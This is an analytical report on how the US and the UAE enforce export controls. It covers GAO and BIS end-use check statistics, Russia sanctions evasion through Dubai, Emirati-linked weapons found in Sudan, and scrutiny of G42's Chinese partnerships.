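American officials carried out more checks in the UAE than in any of the other 12 locations, although Hong Kong and China had more names on the Watch List. The State Department, which licenses arms exports, had a separate watch list with 1,608 names from the UAE, more than any of the other locations except China.

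The UAE, Hong Kong and Singapore accounted for about 36% of all checks but nearly 62% of the unfavorable ones worldwide. GAO does not say how many of the failures were in the UAE, but its percentages imply a combined failure rate for the three of between about 32% and 52%. A third of the 804 checks in the 13 locations failed, or about 265. If no check elsewhere had failed, the three would have had 62% of those failures, or about 164 in 514 checks, a rate of 32%. If they had all 265, the rate would be 52%. The actual rate was probably above 32%, because some of the 608 checks in the rest of the world must have failed too.

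The UAE's own rate could be well above or below the combined rate for the three, and its prominence in the Iran prosecutions does not show which.

### Why did most failures involve unlicensed goods?

Of the 238 unfavorable post-shipment checks in the 13 locations, 223 (94%) concerned goods that exporters had sent without a license. That share rose from 88% in 2008 to 97% in 2010. GAO also counts goods sent under a license exception as unlicensed. Most of these unlicensed exports were probably legal when they left the United States.

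One explanation is that licensing deters diversion. Before approving a license, officials investigate the buyer and may set conditions, and the buyer knows that someone may inspect the goods later. A smuggler would rather buy goods that can be shipped to Dubai without a license. GAO gives a similar example from Hong Kong, where traders could receive certain integrated circuits without a license and then divert them to mainland China, for which a license was required.

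The other explanation is that officials were mostly checking unlicensed goods. GAO's figures imply about 640 checks on such goods in the 13 locations, compared with 804 checks of all kinds. That is roughly 80%, although the comparison is inexact because the 640 may include some checks without a clear result. The share among post-shipment checks alone would have been higher, because the 804 include checks made before a license was granted. If 80% or 90% of the checks were on unlicensed goods, it is not very surprising that 94% of the failures were too.

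The Commerce Department told GAO that checks on licensed goods were more likely than checks on unlicensed goods to result from general concerns about a product or region. The department could check any export because of an investigation or an intelligence tip, and such tips may have led it to the worst of the unlicensed trade.

The State Department's results are another reason to doubt that licensing explains most of the gap. Most arms exports need a license, yet 22% of the department's 492 checks in the same 13 locations were unfavorable. The department also chose its checks partly by looking for warning signs, so the comparison is imperfect. Licensing probably deters some diversion, but the figure of 223 out of 238 greatly overstates how much.

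Officials also learn from a license application who the buyer is and what the goods are for. One Commerce official told GAO that checks would become harder if fewer exports needed licenses. In comments on GAO's draft, the department said it already checked unlicensed goods "without significant difficulty." The disagreement matters again because a July 2026 rule, summarized by the legal publisher Conventus Law, lets approved companies in the UAE receive AI chips without individual licenses.

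### A third unfavorable does not mean a third diverted

As an invented example, suppose American companies sent 30,000 shipments to Dubai over three years and traders diverted 300 of them. Officials with good tips chose 210 shipments to check, and 70 failed. The failure rate would be a third, although only 1% of all shipments were diverted. If the officials had chosen the 210 at random, they would have expected to find about two diverted shipments. Using tips, they could have found the same 70 if traders had diverted 3,000 shipments instead of 300, so the failure rate is very little help in estimating the total number diverted.

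Some unfavorable checks involved no diverted goods. By subtraction, about 27 of the 265 unfavorable checks took place before licensing, when the goods were still in the United States. BIS can also rate a check unfavorable because it distrusts the buyer, without proof that a particular item went to Iran.

The figures could also miss diversion in other ways. GAO's failure rate leaves out inconclusive checks, even though a company that nobody can find is a cause for concern. Of 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that BIS linked mainly to Russia or Belarus, 38 were unfavorable and 94 were unverified, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. Even after a favorable check, the buyer can still resell the goods.

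Correcting for how officials chose their targets would require knowing their method. The inspector general interviewed the eight specialists who selected the Russia and Belarus checks and found that most did not know or use the agency's main targeting guidelines. One searched shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. The specialists kept no record of the analysis behind their choices.

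### What happened after a failed check

Commerce Department guidance required officials to put every company with an unfavorable check on the Watch List. GAO drew a random sample of 56 checks in Hong Kong, Singapore and the UAE, from fiscal 2009 to mid-2011, and asked the department about 26 unfavorable ones. It got no confirmation that any of the companies involved had been added to the list. Some may have been added, and GAO warned that the sample was too small to represent all checks. The State Department, by contrast, could show that it had added or updated the names in 9 of 11 unfavorable checks that GAO sent it, and had referred 6 to its enforcement staff.

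Even a complete Watch List would have missed much of the problem, because officials use it to screen license applications and nearly all the failed post-shipment checks concerned goods for which nobody had applied for a license. A Dubai trader could fail a check, go on the list and keep buying the same parts. American suppliers would not know the trader was listed, because the list is internal. To stop the purchases, BIS had to open an investigation or put the trader on a public list. In August 2008, after widening the grounds for putting companies on the Entity List, it stopped adding names to the Unverified List, which it later revived.

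The 2026 audit found that follow-up was still poor. The sample covers checks related to Russia and Belarus in several countries, so it does not give results for the UAE, but the problems were in BIS's own offices:

- Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had not led to an investigative lead, although the rules required one.
- BIS never added 15 of the parties from the 94 unverified checks to the Watch List, and it added 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days.
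- Only 8 of the 94 unverified checks led to a listing on the public Unverified List.
- In 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors examined closely, the case system lacked supporting records. For seven, the specialists could not find even the report of the visit.

In one case, a company did not answer the officer's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed the missed nomination on staff turnover, and the late Watch List entries on the heavy workload after the United States tightened its sanctions on Russia. An investigation usually takes another four or five years.

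### How many inspectors are there now?

In 2010 a member of Congress complained that the Commerce Department had only one person in the UAE to carry out these checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists eleven officer positions worldwide and still shows one location in the UAE, the consulate in Dubai. It lists two officers each for Beijing and Frankfurt but gives no number for Dubai. The Dubai office also provides information on trade controls in Israel and Malta. The bureau does not say how many countries each officer covers.

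The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. Export control officers did about 88% of the checks, which would be around 147 each, or almost three a week, if eleven officers shared the work equally. Agents from the United States also travel to countries outside the officers' regions.

The worldwide total rose from 489 checks with a clear result in fiscal 2010 to about 1,500 checks a year in fiscal 2022 and 2023, though part of the increase may come from counting inconclusive checks as well. The annual report does not list how many of the 1,840 checks were in the UAE. If the country still had 15% of the total, there would have been about 275, far more than one officer's average load, so either its share has fallen or the Dubai office has had help.

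BIS may already have more people abroad than its web page lists. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported a plan to increase export control officers overseas from 12 to 30. A year later, the head of BIS put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25 and asked Congress for enough money to have 65 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The 25 may include people in other jobs or positions that BIS had not yet filled. Kessler said enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and requested $301 million for them in fiscal 2027, up from $122 million. The agency's whole budget would rise from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*.

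More officers could visit more warehouses, but they would still depend on specialists to choose the targets, and those specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) found that BIS's core computer systems dated to 2006 and that the agency could not afford modern ones. BIS has since told the inspector general that it is working on automated tools, subject to funding.

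The inspector general and BIS also disagree about how many checks are enough. The inspector general criticized BIS for checking less than 1% of exported items. BIS replied that most American exports are outside its authority and that many, such as farm products, pose little risk. That is a fair objection to the percentage, but it doesn't show how many risky shipments BIS left unchecked. The inspector general asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needed to check. BIS refused, saying that an arbitrary number would push officers to rush. The inspector general pointed out that BIS already sets an annual target for checks.

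## What did the sanctions on Russia reveal about UAE enforcement?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and several other countries restricted sales to Russia of electronics and other goods with military uses. The UAE did not join them. A trader could buy Western chips, bring them to Dubai and resell them to Russia, often breaking only foreign laws.

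### When a sale breaks American law but not Emirati law

American export law applies to American goods abroad and can also cover goods made elsewhere. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which Washington extended to Russia in February 2022, it covers some foreign goods made with specified American technology, software or equipment. A Dubai trader who sells a Taiwanese-made processor to Russia may therefore break American law even if neither he nor the processor has ever been in the United States. European controls have a shorter reach. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) urge other governments to copy the American rule.

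Under Emirati law, a shipment's legality depends on whether the item is on the UAE's own control list and whether the trader has a permit. In September 2023 Bloomberg reported, in a story republished by airfreight.news, that the UAE would have to expand its list to match the goods Western governments most wanted to keep from Russia, so some of those goods were presumably not on it.

| What a Dubai company sends to Russia | American export rules | Emirati law before late 2023 |
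|---|---|---|
| American chip not on the UAE list | Normally a violation without an American license | Normally lawful |
| American chip on the UAE list, with an Emirati permit | Normally a violation without an American license | Lawful |
| American chip on the UAE list, without a permit | Normally a violation without an American license | A violation |
| Chinese part made without American technology | Generally not covered, though the US Treasury can still sanction the seller | Lawful unless listed |

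Even a large rise in chip sales to Russia is much better evidence of what Emirati policy allowed than of failures to enforce the law. Emirati officials failed to enforce it only if they let listed goods leave without a permit or accepted papers they should have known were false. Trade statistics do not record permits, so they cannot show how often that happened.

Western officials knew they were asking for voluntary help. On a visit to Kazakhstan, another country that had not imposed sanctions, EU sanctions envoy David O'Sullivan said, "We fully respect the decision not to align with our sanctions," according to The Astana Times' *EU Special Envoy for Sanctions Visits Kazakhstan*. He added that a reputation for sanctions evasion would hurt a country that wanted European trade and investment.

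### What the trade figures show

Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System (HS), a set of international product codes. Western governments used it to draw up a list of "common high priority items," the goods Russia's arms makers most need from abroad. The list had 45 six-digit codes in September 2023 and later grew to 50. Integrated circuits top the list: processors and controllers (HS 8542.31), memory chips (8542.32), amplifiers (8542.33) and other circuits (8542.39).

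The best figures come from the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, which obtained Russian customs records of individual shipments. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024), in *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*, found that 0.4% of Russia's priority imports arrived from the UAE in 2021 and 4.2% in 2023. Applied to their import totals, these shares give roughly $50 million and $525 million, a tenfold rise. The UAE was still a minor route in 2023, when mainland China shipped 56.3% of the goods, Hong Kong 19.3% and Turkey 5.7%.

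Companies that sold goods to Russia did not always ship them from their own country. For January to October 2023, Bilousova and colleagues traced 5.0% of Russia's priority imports to shipments from the UAE, but only 3.3% to sellers based there. The gap, worth about $150 million, suggests that companies elsewhere were using the UAE only to move goods. For a wider group of components, which included car parts, UAE companies sold 4.2%, but only 3.7% was shipped from the UAE. Some UAE companies were apparently selling goods that never passed through an Emirati port, where customs officers might have seen them.

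Figures for the UAE's total exports to Russia differ widely. The table compares estimates from the trade data site OEC and from Russia's trade minister, as reported in Middle East Briefing's *UAE – Russia Bilateral Trade Up 68% In 2022*, with those in Trading Economics' *United Arab Emirates Exports to Russia*.

| What the figure covers | Year | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UAE exports to Russia | 2017 | $537 million | OEC |
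| All UAE exports to Russia | 2022 | $2.47 billion | OEC |
| Computers | 2022 | $244 million | OEC |
| All Russian imports from the UAE | 2022 | $500 million | Russian minister |
| All UAE exports to Russia | 2024 | $4.43 billion | Trading Economics |
| Machinery, including computers (HS chapter 84) | 2024 | $2.82 billion | Trading Economics |
| Electrical equipment, including chips (HS chapter 85) | 2024 | $136.5 million | Trading Economics |

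OEC's total for 2022 is five times the minister's. One possible reason is that Russia may count a Chinese phone shipped from Dubai as an import from China. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, reports that the UAE's deliveries of electronics to Russia grew sevenfold in 2022 and those of microchips fifteenfold. The amounts may still have been small if they grew from almost nothing. The commentary also calls the UAE's exports negligible, at just over 5% of trade between the two countries. That share fits the minister's figures, whereas OEC's would make it about 23%.

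The 2024 breakdown needs even more caution. Trading Economics names the UN's trade database as its source, but the April 2026 *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock) reports that the UAE gives that database no product-level figures. If the breakdown is right, the largest electrical category was headphones, microphones and loudspeakers, at $58 million.

The UAE's imports are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg reported a surge in the country's purchases of semiconductors and advanced electronics from Europe and the United States in the 18 months to September 2023, but did not quantify it. Western countries sell far more of these goods to the UAE than the UAE has ever been found to send to Russia, so Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the tracker's July edition, consider it unfeasible to attribute a rise in such sales to sanctions evasion.

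Even Russian customs records leave much uncertain. Code 8542.31 covers both controllers for household appliances and processors for missiles, and the same chip can serve as either. The British newspaper i reported that Russia had put microchips from fridges in guided missiles. Some traders charge Russia a markup, which makes the recorded values rise faster than the quantities. Some sales are also exempt from the sanctions, as Bilousova and colleagues point out.

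### From Brooklyn to Russia

A criminal case in New York shows how American parts reached Russia through UAE companies. Russian companies sent their orders to Nikolay Goltsev, a Canadian. According to the US Department of Justice, he contacted American manufacturers and distributors under names such as "Nick Stevens" and "Gio Ross." He and Salimdzhon Nasriddinov, who lived in New York, bought the parts through two companies, SH Brothers and SN Electronics, and had them delivered to addresses in Brooklyn.

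To the manufacturer, this was a sale within the United States, with no foreign consignee to look up and no reason to ask about an export license. The two men then shipped the parts to front companies in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the UAE, which sent them on to Russia. SH Brothers made hundreds of shipments, worth over $7 million.

American prosecutors charged the two men and a third defendant in October 2023. Euromaidan Press' *US charges trio for smuggling electronics to Russia's military* (2023) lists Russian weapons named in the case, including the Ka-52 attack helicopter, the Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone and the T-72B3 tank. The US Department of Justice describes some of the components as critical to Russia's precision-guided weapons. Goltsev and Nasriddinov later pleaded guilty.

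The pleas establish what the men in Brooklyn did, but not whether the UAE companies broke Emirati law, which would depend on what the parts were and which permits the companies had. The $7 million also covers all five routes, so the UAE's share may have been small. The parts left from New York, so American officials had the first chance to stop them.

Other accounts of the route are allegations. In October 2022 American prosecutors indicted five Russians over electronics allegedly sold to Russian arms makers, and separately charged three Latvians and a Ukrainian over a high-precision grinding machine. The Taipei Times (2022) reports that the two schemes used front companies in several places, including Dubai, and that some of the electronics had turned up on the battlefield in Ukraine.

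*Russia Organized Starlink Supply for Its Military Through the UAE*, an article from the Ukrainian defense news site Militarnyi, describes how satellite internet terminals allegedly reached Russian forces. Traders declared them as "other electronic components" or as civilian goods. Papers for one set of marine terminals in June 2025 listed the address of a Dutch company, and earlier papers listed the address of a Tesla dealership in Amsterdam. If traders showed such papers to Dubai Customs, it had grounds to act whether or not the UAE had sanctioned Russia, but they may have shown them only to Russian customs.

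### The envoys' visit and the 2023 restriction

On September 5, 2023, the US and EU sanctions envoys and a senior British Foreign Office official held talks in the UAE, after an earlier round in February. They met officials from the export control office, the central bank and three ministries, according to the Khaleej Times, a Dubai newspaper. Bloomberg's sources said the visitors complained that Dubai was still a key transshipment point for parts Russia needed in the war.

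The UAE described its meeting with the US, EU and UK as a chance to explain an export control system that already worked. In *UAE discusses cooperation on export controls with US, EU and UK*, a report by the UAE radio station Hit 96.7, Saeed Al Hajeri of the foreign ministry said his country "is continuously monitoring the export of dual-use products" and had "clear and robust processes in place."

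Later that month Bloomberg reported that the UAE was considering export licenses for about 45 categories of goods (the South China Morning Post also carried the story, as *UAE mulls export controls on items sanctioned by US, EU*). Companies re-exporting the goods would have to provide evidence that they were for civilian use. Some of Bloomberg's sources said the licenses could also help the UAE get off the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. The EU could also threaten to ban exports of key goods to countries that helped Russia get around sanctions, a power it had given itself in June.

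In November 2023, the European Commission told EU governments that the UAE had agreed to restrict re-exports of sensitive goods to Russia. Bloomberg also reported this, in an article reposted in *Russia-Ukraine War* (Bumfrey, 2023). The Kyiv Independent quoted the UAE's reply that it limits sales and onward shipments of "identified dual-use products to conflict zones." This wording does not mention Russia and could equally describe an existing practice or a new commitment.

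The government does not appear to have published a decree or a list of goods for this restriction, so traders and outsiders cannot tell exactly what it forbids. They had the same problem for years after the 2007 export law. Bloomberg reported that the restriction covers direct re-exports, so a trader might get around it by sending goods to Kyrgyzstan first. Still, the UAE had apparently agreed to limit a legal trade, although it had refused to take sides and no UN resolution required the limit. It came off the grey list three months later because of its financial reforms.

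### Listing companies one at a time

Western governments were already acting against individual companies. One round of American sanctions covered 29 entities and 25 people, including two companies in the UAE, according to the trade law firm ST&R. BlackSeaNews' *Hulm Al Sahra Electric Devices Trading (Hulm Al Sahra)* lists the measures against an electronics trader in Sharjah. The United States sanctioned the company on April 12, 2023, and added export restrictions six months later, on October 11. Ukraine imposed its own sanctions in November.

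In November 2023, a week before the news of the UAE's restriction, the US Treasury's *Treasury Hardens Sanctions With 130 New Russian Evasion and Military-Industrial Targets* (2023) described China, Turkey and the UAE as "hubs for exporting, reexporting, and transshipping" foreign technology to Russia. It also said Russia was exploiting "otherwise legitimate economic relationships" with them, which stops short of accusing the three governments. In another round of sanctions on May 1, 2024, nearly 60 of the targets were in seven countries, including the UAE, according to the US Treasury (2024).

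The EU had sanctioned several UAE companies by September 2023. *Sanctions 2026*, a guide from the legal publisher Chambers, reports that each EU package in 2025 put more foreign companies under stricter export controls or transaction bans, most of them in China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the UAE and Central Asia (Ostrovskis, Cauvin and colleagues, 2026). When the EU first used its power against a whole country, it chose Kyrgyzstan, according to Chambers. So far, the EU has acted only against particular companies in the UAE, a much more important trading partner.

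Such measures have the same weakness as the Mayrow listings, since a trader can register another company. On July 20, 2026, the Treasury's sanctions office added an Arabic alias to its entry for ATS Heavy Equipment, a spare parts company in Dubai already sanctioned over Russia (OFAC, *Russia-related Designations Updates*, 2026). The alias, Alwaha Alsafra General Trading, does not resemble the English name, so a supplier who had checked the alias against the list a week earlier would probably have found no match.

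### Did the trade fall or move elsewhere?

Public data are too incomplete for a proper assessment of UAE enforcement. Russian customs records became much less complete after 2023, just when the restriction would have begun to take effect. Researchers now rely on the exports other countries report, but the UAE does not report its exports in enough detail. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that the countries in their data supply 97% to 98% of Russia's imports. However, that estimate covers imports of all kinds, and the UAE, which is missing from their data, alone shipped over 4% of the priority goods in 2023.

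The change in data also helps explain why the same institute published such different results. In 2024 it found that Russia's priority imports had almost recovered, to 2% below their pre-invasion level, but in 2026 it found that they had fallen by more than half for an extended period. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their newer method systematically undercounts evasion, so at least part of the fall probably comes from missing records.

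In July 2023 O'Sullivan said that countries on the transit routes "have moved to make it more difficult, if not impossible" to re-export the goods (Jones (2023), Euronews). Two years later, EU officials reported some success with Armenia, India, Serbia and Uzbekistan but continuing problems with the UAE, Turkey and Kazakhstan (Kun.uz (2025)). This is reasonable evidence that the UAE route stayed open, though the officials gave no figure for it.

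By then O'Sullivan was attributing about 80% of cases to China and Hong Kong. He was still calling China the main problem in June 2026, when Euronews (2026) reported that the EU's latest package had listed up to 56 companies linked to Russian arms production, many of them Chinese. The UAE's share of the trade may well have shrunk, but this could have happened without any fall in shipments from Dubai if China's sales grew fast enough.

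Russia's purchases from India show how quickly a trade route can open and close. In 2023, Russia bought at most about $10 million a month of discrete electronic components, navigation equipment and similar goods from India. It bought $137 million worth in August 2024 and $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues link the drop to a letter that a senior US Treasury official reportedly sent to India's bankers in July, hinting at sanctions on banks that handled such payments. The letter apparently reduced this trade more in two months than sanctions on individual companies usually do in a year. The US could threaten Dubai's banks in the same way, but without monthly figures from the UAE, nobody outside government can see how its traders responded.

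### The UAE's standing in 2026

Critics think the UAE's conduct goes beyond neutrality. The Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, puts the country high on its list of Russia's enablers (CEPA). The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia seeks partners among Persian Gulf states* calls the UAE a hub that offers Russians opportunities for "business and sanctions evasion." The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks the UAE has also moved closer to Russia politically. It cites a December 2025 UAE statement condemning an alleged Ukrainian drone attack on a residence of President Vladimir Putin, although nobody produced hard evidence of the attack.

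Emirati officials are open about their country's trade with Russia. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Relationships* puts it at about $12 billion in 2025 and lists machinery, vehicles and electrical equipment as Russia's main purchases. The officials say they monitor the sensitive part of this trade, and some American officials have praised them. Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, told companies that the UAE had been ahead of its region on export controls, according to the US-UAE Business Council's *Assistant Secretary of Commerce Bullish on Bilateral Strategic Technology Cooperation*. However, the council exists to promote trade between the two countries, and being ahead of the region was not a high standard. The officials and their critics may both be right, because the UAE could enforce its own rules faithfully and still be very useful to Russia.

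Washington has pursued closer cooperation with the UAE despite the Russian trade. At talks on March 26, 2026, the two governments agreed to "deepen technical exchanges" on export controls and investment screening, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). In July the United States moved the UAE into a favored group for American exports. The UAE's ambassador in Washington welcomed this as recognition of "one of the most steadfast US allies" (Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*). The Treasury updated its entry for the Dubai spare parts company ten days later.

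Meanwhile, a trade and investment agreement between the UAE and Russia had come into effect by late August 2026. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE-Russia trade and investment agreement comes into effect*, expects it to lower barriers to entry in both markets.

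## Have the UAE government or its main AI company passed on controlled technology?

Most people in the diversion cases were private traders, like the managers of Mayrow General Trading. The Emirati state is far more directly involved in large AI data centers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind the biggest of these centers. Customs officers are much less likely to stop a shipment of servers that belongs to G42 than one that belongs to a private trader.

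The clearest evidence of how the UAE government treats goods it has promised to keep involves weapons. Weapons are not dual-use goods, but governments often require end-user certificates for them too, which bar re-export without the seller's permission.

### Mortar rounds, engines and armored vehicles

In November 2024 a militia allied with Sudan's army captured a Rapid Support Forces (RSF) supply convoy in North Darfur. The RSF is a paramilitary group that has been fighting the army since April 2023. Militia members posted pictures of 81mm mortar rounds with a visible serial number. Bulgaria told UN investigators that it had shipped rounds with the same number to the UAE military in 2019, according to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE (2025). AANTV reports that Bulgaria also told them it had not authorized any re-export.

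This evidence is unusually good because the exporting government confirmed the match. It doesn't show who took the rounds from the UAE to Darfur, and the pictures came from the RSF's enemies. But the buyer was the Emirati military rather than a trading company, so if the pictures are genuine, the military either passed the rounds on or lost control of them.

That same month, April 2025, the UAE's mission to the UN welcomed a new report from the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions on Sudan. In a statement carried by Gulf Today (2025), the mission claimed that the report refuted the Sudanese army's accusations and found "no verifiable evidence" of Emirati involvement in the war. But the panel was still investigating the mortar rounds, and the lack of a finding against the UAE does not clear it.

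British-made Cummins engines also turned up in Sudan, in some of the Nimr armored vehicles that the RSF lost in Khartoum and Omdurman. Edge Group, an Emirati state company, makes the vehicles. allAfrica's *Sudan* describes the evidence, which includes photographs and dossiers submitted to the UN. Sudan's army, which has an obvious interest in blaming the UAE, compiled at least some of the dossiers. However, a British minister told members of Parliament that the government knew of a small number of British-made items in Sudan, according to Particle.news' *UN Report Accuses UAE of Routing UK-Made Military Gear to Militias*. Whether the UAE broke a promise by passing on the vehicles depends on the terms of the British licenses. Engines are also harder to control than mortar rounds, because the buyer builds them into its own products.

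Britain says it reviews every license for the risk of diversion, and the UAE denies arming the RSF or any other militia. In October 2026 Amjad Farid, an adviser to Sudan's army-led ruling council, complained that Britain was still licensing military exports to the UAE while calling for the publication of a UN report on Darfur (allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026)).

The UAE had faced similar accusations over earlier wars. In December 2019, UN experts reported that the UAE, Jordan and Turkey had routinely sent weapons to Libya despite a UN embargo. In Yemen, where the UAE fought in a Saudi-led coalition, CNN reported in February 2019 that American-made armored vehicles had ended up with local militias. A senior Emirati official denied that the UAE had broken any end-user agreement. He argued that one of the militias, the Giants Brigade, was under Emirati supervision, so its vehicles were still in the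 coalition's possession.

### The supply network behind the RSF

In early 2024 the panel of experts described a supply route to the RSF through Chad. Local sources told the panel that small convoys of trucks carried weapons, including drones, anti-aircraft missiles and mortars, into Darfur. Sudan War Monitor's *Full Text* concludes that the UAE violated the UN arms embargo, but that is the website's own legal judgment. The Financial Times' *UAE denies sending weapons to paramilitary group in Sudan war* reports that the UAE told the panel its flights had carried humanitarian aid, including supplies for a hospital it had set up.

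Outsiders have struggled to establish what the planes carried. In a leaked paper reported by Sudan Tribune, UN experts noted that some aircraft had disappeared from radar and that some operators had past links to illicit arms transfers. But they could not verify the cargo and thought it "premature to infer" an arms network from the flights.

Andreas Krieg, an academic at King's College London, believes that the UAE originally delivered some of the RSF's weapons to a faction in eastern Libya. He thinks the weapons then went to Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, which moved them through the Central African Republic (SourceMaterial's *UAE 'used Russian mercenary group to arm Sudan rebels'*). If he is right, the UAE may not have known where its weapons would end up.

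In September 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan found reasonable grounds to believe that a network had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign fighters. The mission's chair, Mohamed Chande Othman, told the council that the network linked individuals and entities in the UAE, Chad, Libya and Somalia (UNOG Newsroom's *HRC63* (2026)). Close to 2,000 Colombian contractors may have taken part, some operating and maintaining the RSF's drones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes*.

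"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court uses. The mission also attributed a significant role to people and companies "operating from, registered in, or linked to the United Arab Emirates", quoted in Africanews' *Transnational network fuelling war in Sudan, UN report claims* (2026). That wording could describe a private company acting on its own. The mission had only begun to investigate the army's foreign suppliers, so its findings about the two sides are not yet comparable.

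The UAE cooperated with the mission, unlike either side in Sudan's war. It replied that it had investigated entities under its jurisdiction and found no evidence against them, according to The National's *UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones in attacks* (2026). It also rejected the report's allegations and said it had supplied no arms and had fully complied with the sanctions (Ata, 2026, *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*).

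Whether the state itself was involved depends largely on what happened at its military bases. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in May that Colombian contractors linked to atrocities had trained there. It argued that the authorities in such a centralized state must have known. Emirati law also requires private security companies to coordinate with the authorities. Neither the UAE nor GSSG, the security company that Human Rights Watch wants the UN to investigate, answered its letters. In December, Human Rights Watch accused the authorities directly. Its *Sudan* (2026) concludes that they trained the contractors and gave them instructions.

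These findings come from a campaigning organization, and the UAE has consistently denied arming either side. But its denial is harder to believe when fighters trained on Emirati military bases than when a trader shipped a crate from a free zone. The combined evidence makes it likely that at least part of the Emirati state knew about the support for the RSF. There is less public evidence that senior officials ordered the transfer of particular weapons.

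The UN arms embargo covers only Darfur, so sending arms elsewhere in Sudan does not necessarily violate it. The United States tried to extend the embargo to the whole country and to restrict drones and dual-use technology, but it withdrew the proposal in October 2026 after Russia opposed it. The Security Council instead extended the existing sanctions until December 11 (Boechat (2026), in *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December*). Bulgaria's refusal to authorize re-export of the mortar rounds applied to any destination.

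### G42 and its Chinese partners

The concerns about G42 are mostly about China. The table shows what the main claims rest on.

| Claim | Basis | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| The national security adviser chairs G42 | Public record | Well documented |
| G42 relied on Chinese equipment | Unnamed American officials, and G42's promise to change suppliers | The company's promise supports the general point |
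| American technology could reach China through G42 | A congressional letter citing documents and press reports | A warning about risk, with no specific diverted item |
| G42 gave Huawei software that improved Chinese missiles | Unnamed sources describing American intelligence | G42 denies it, and the intelligence is not public |
| G42 removed Huawei | A White House adviser speaking on the record | Good support, but not a published inspection |

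In November 2023 *The New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported that the Biden administration had pressed G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies. One was Huawei, a telecommunications company under American sanctions, which had provided G42's technology infrastructure (Fortune, 2023).

Within about ten days, G42 announced that it would switch from Chinese to American hardware suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times*, "We cannot work with both sides," according to another article in Fortune (2023). He described the switch as a commercial choice and admitted no wrongdoing. Still, a company with no significant Chinese equipment would have had little reason to make the announcement.

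In a letter dated January 3, 2024, and published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), the committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List. He wrote that Xiao was affiliated with a large network of Emirati and Chinese companies that developed dual-use technology and supported the Chinese military. He cited documents the committee had reviewed but did not attach them.

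Gallagher was concerned about G42's relationship with BGI, a Chinese genetics company. The Bureau of Industry and Security had put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List in March 2023, and he feared that G42 would help BGI analyze genetic data from Americans. He also warned that Huawei could gain access to advanced hardware and cloud computing through G42. Customers can use chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet, so an inspector could find every server in place and still miss this kind of access.

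The letter also criticized research links between American laboratories, an Emirati university and Chinese institutions. The parties had publicly announced many of these partnerships. Gallagher wanted the Commerce Department to find out whether they had also been used to transfer technology illegally. He named no American chip, program or file that had reached China this way, so his letter is better evidence that technology could have been diverted than that it was.

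In February 2024, news emerged that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Gallagher said he was glad to see the company reduce its exposure, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). The sale removed a financial link but did not undo any sharing of data or technology that may already have taken place.

### What did G42 promise Microsoft?

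Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. The companies said that a binding agreement, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments, would ensure that they developed and used AI securely. Microsoft said the deal resulted from close consultation with both governments. Press reports at the time said G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

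Two months later Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the partnership a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei (Fortune (2024)). Washington had wanted that result, and Chhabra was explaining why the government supported the deal. He gave no inspection results. To test his claim, an inspector would need an inventory of G42's equipment and access to its sites.

Changing one company's suppliers also does not remove Chinese technology from the country. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, advises US officials to ask what the Emirati government is doing to make companies other than G42 reduce their dependence on China (*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*). Even if G42's servers were entirely American, its data might pass through another company's Chinese equipment.

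### The intelligence about Chinese missiles

The most serious allegation against G42 became public in October 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had collected information in 2022 suggesting that G42 had given technology to Huawei. China allegedly used it to improve two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and the PL-17. According to Middle East Eye's account of the report, the newspaper's sources said the technology included software for optimizing the missiles' flight.

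G42 rejected the claims as "false and defamatory allegations." It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and American officials disagreed about how worrying the episode was. Some thought G42 might not have known the potential military uses of all its technology. Middle East Eye reported that the UAE may not have broken any law. There is no public evidence that the software came from the United States or needed an American license. Even if the account is accurate, it may therefore not be a case of diversion.

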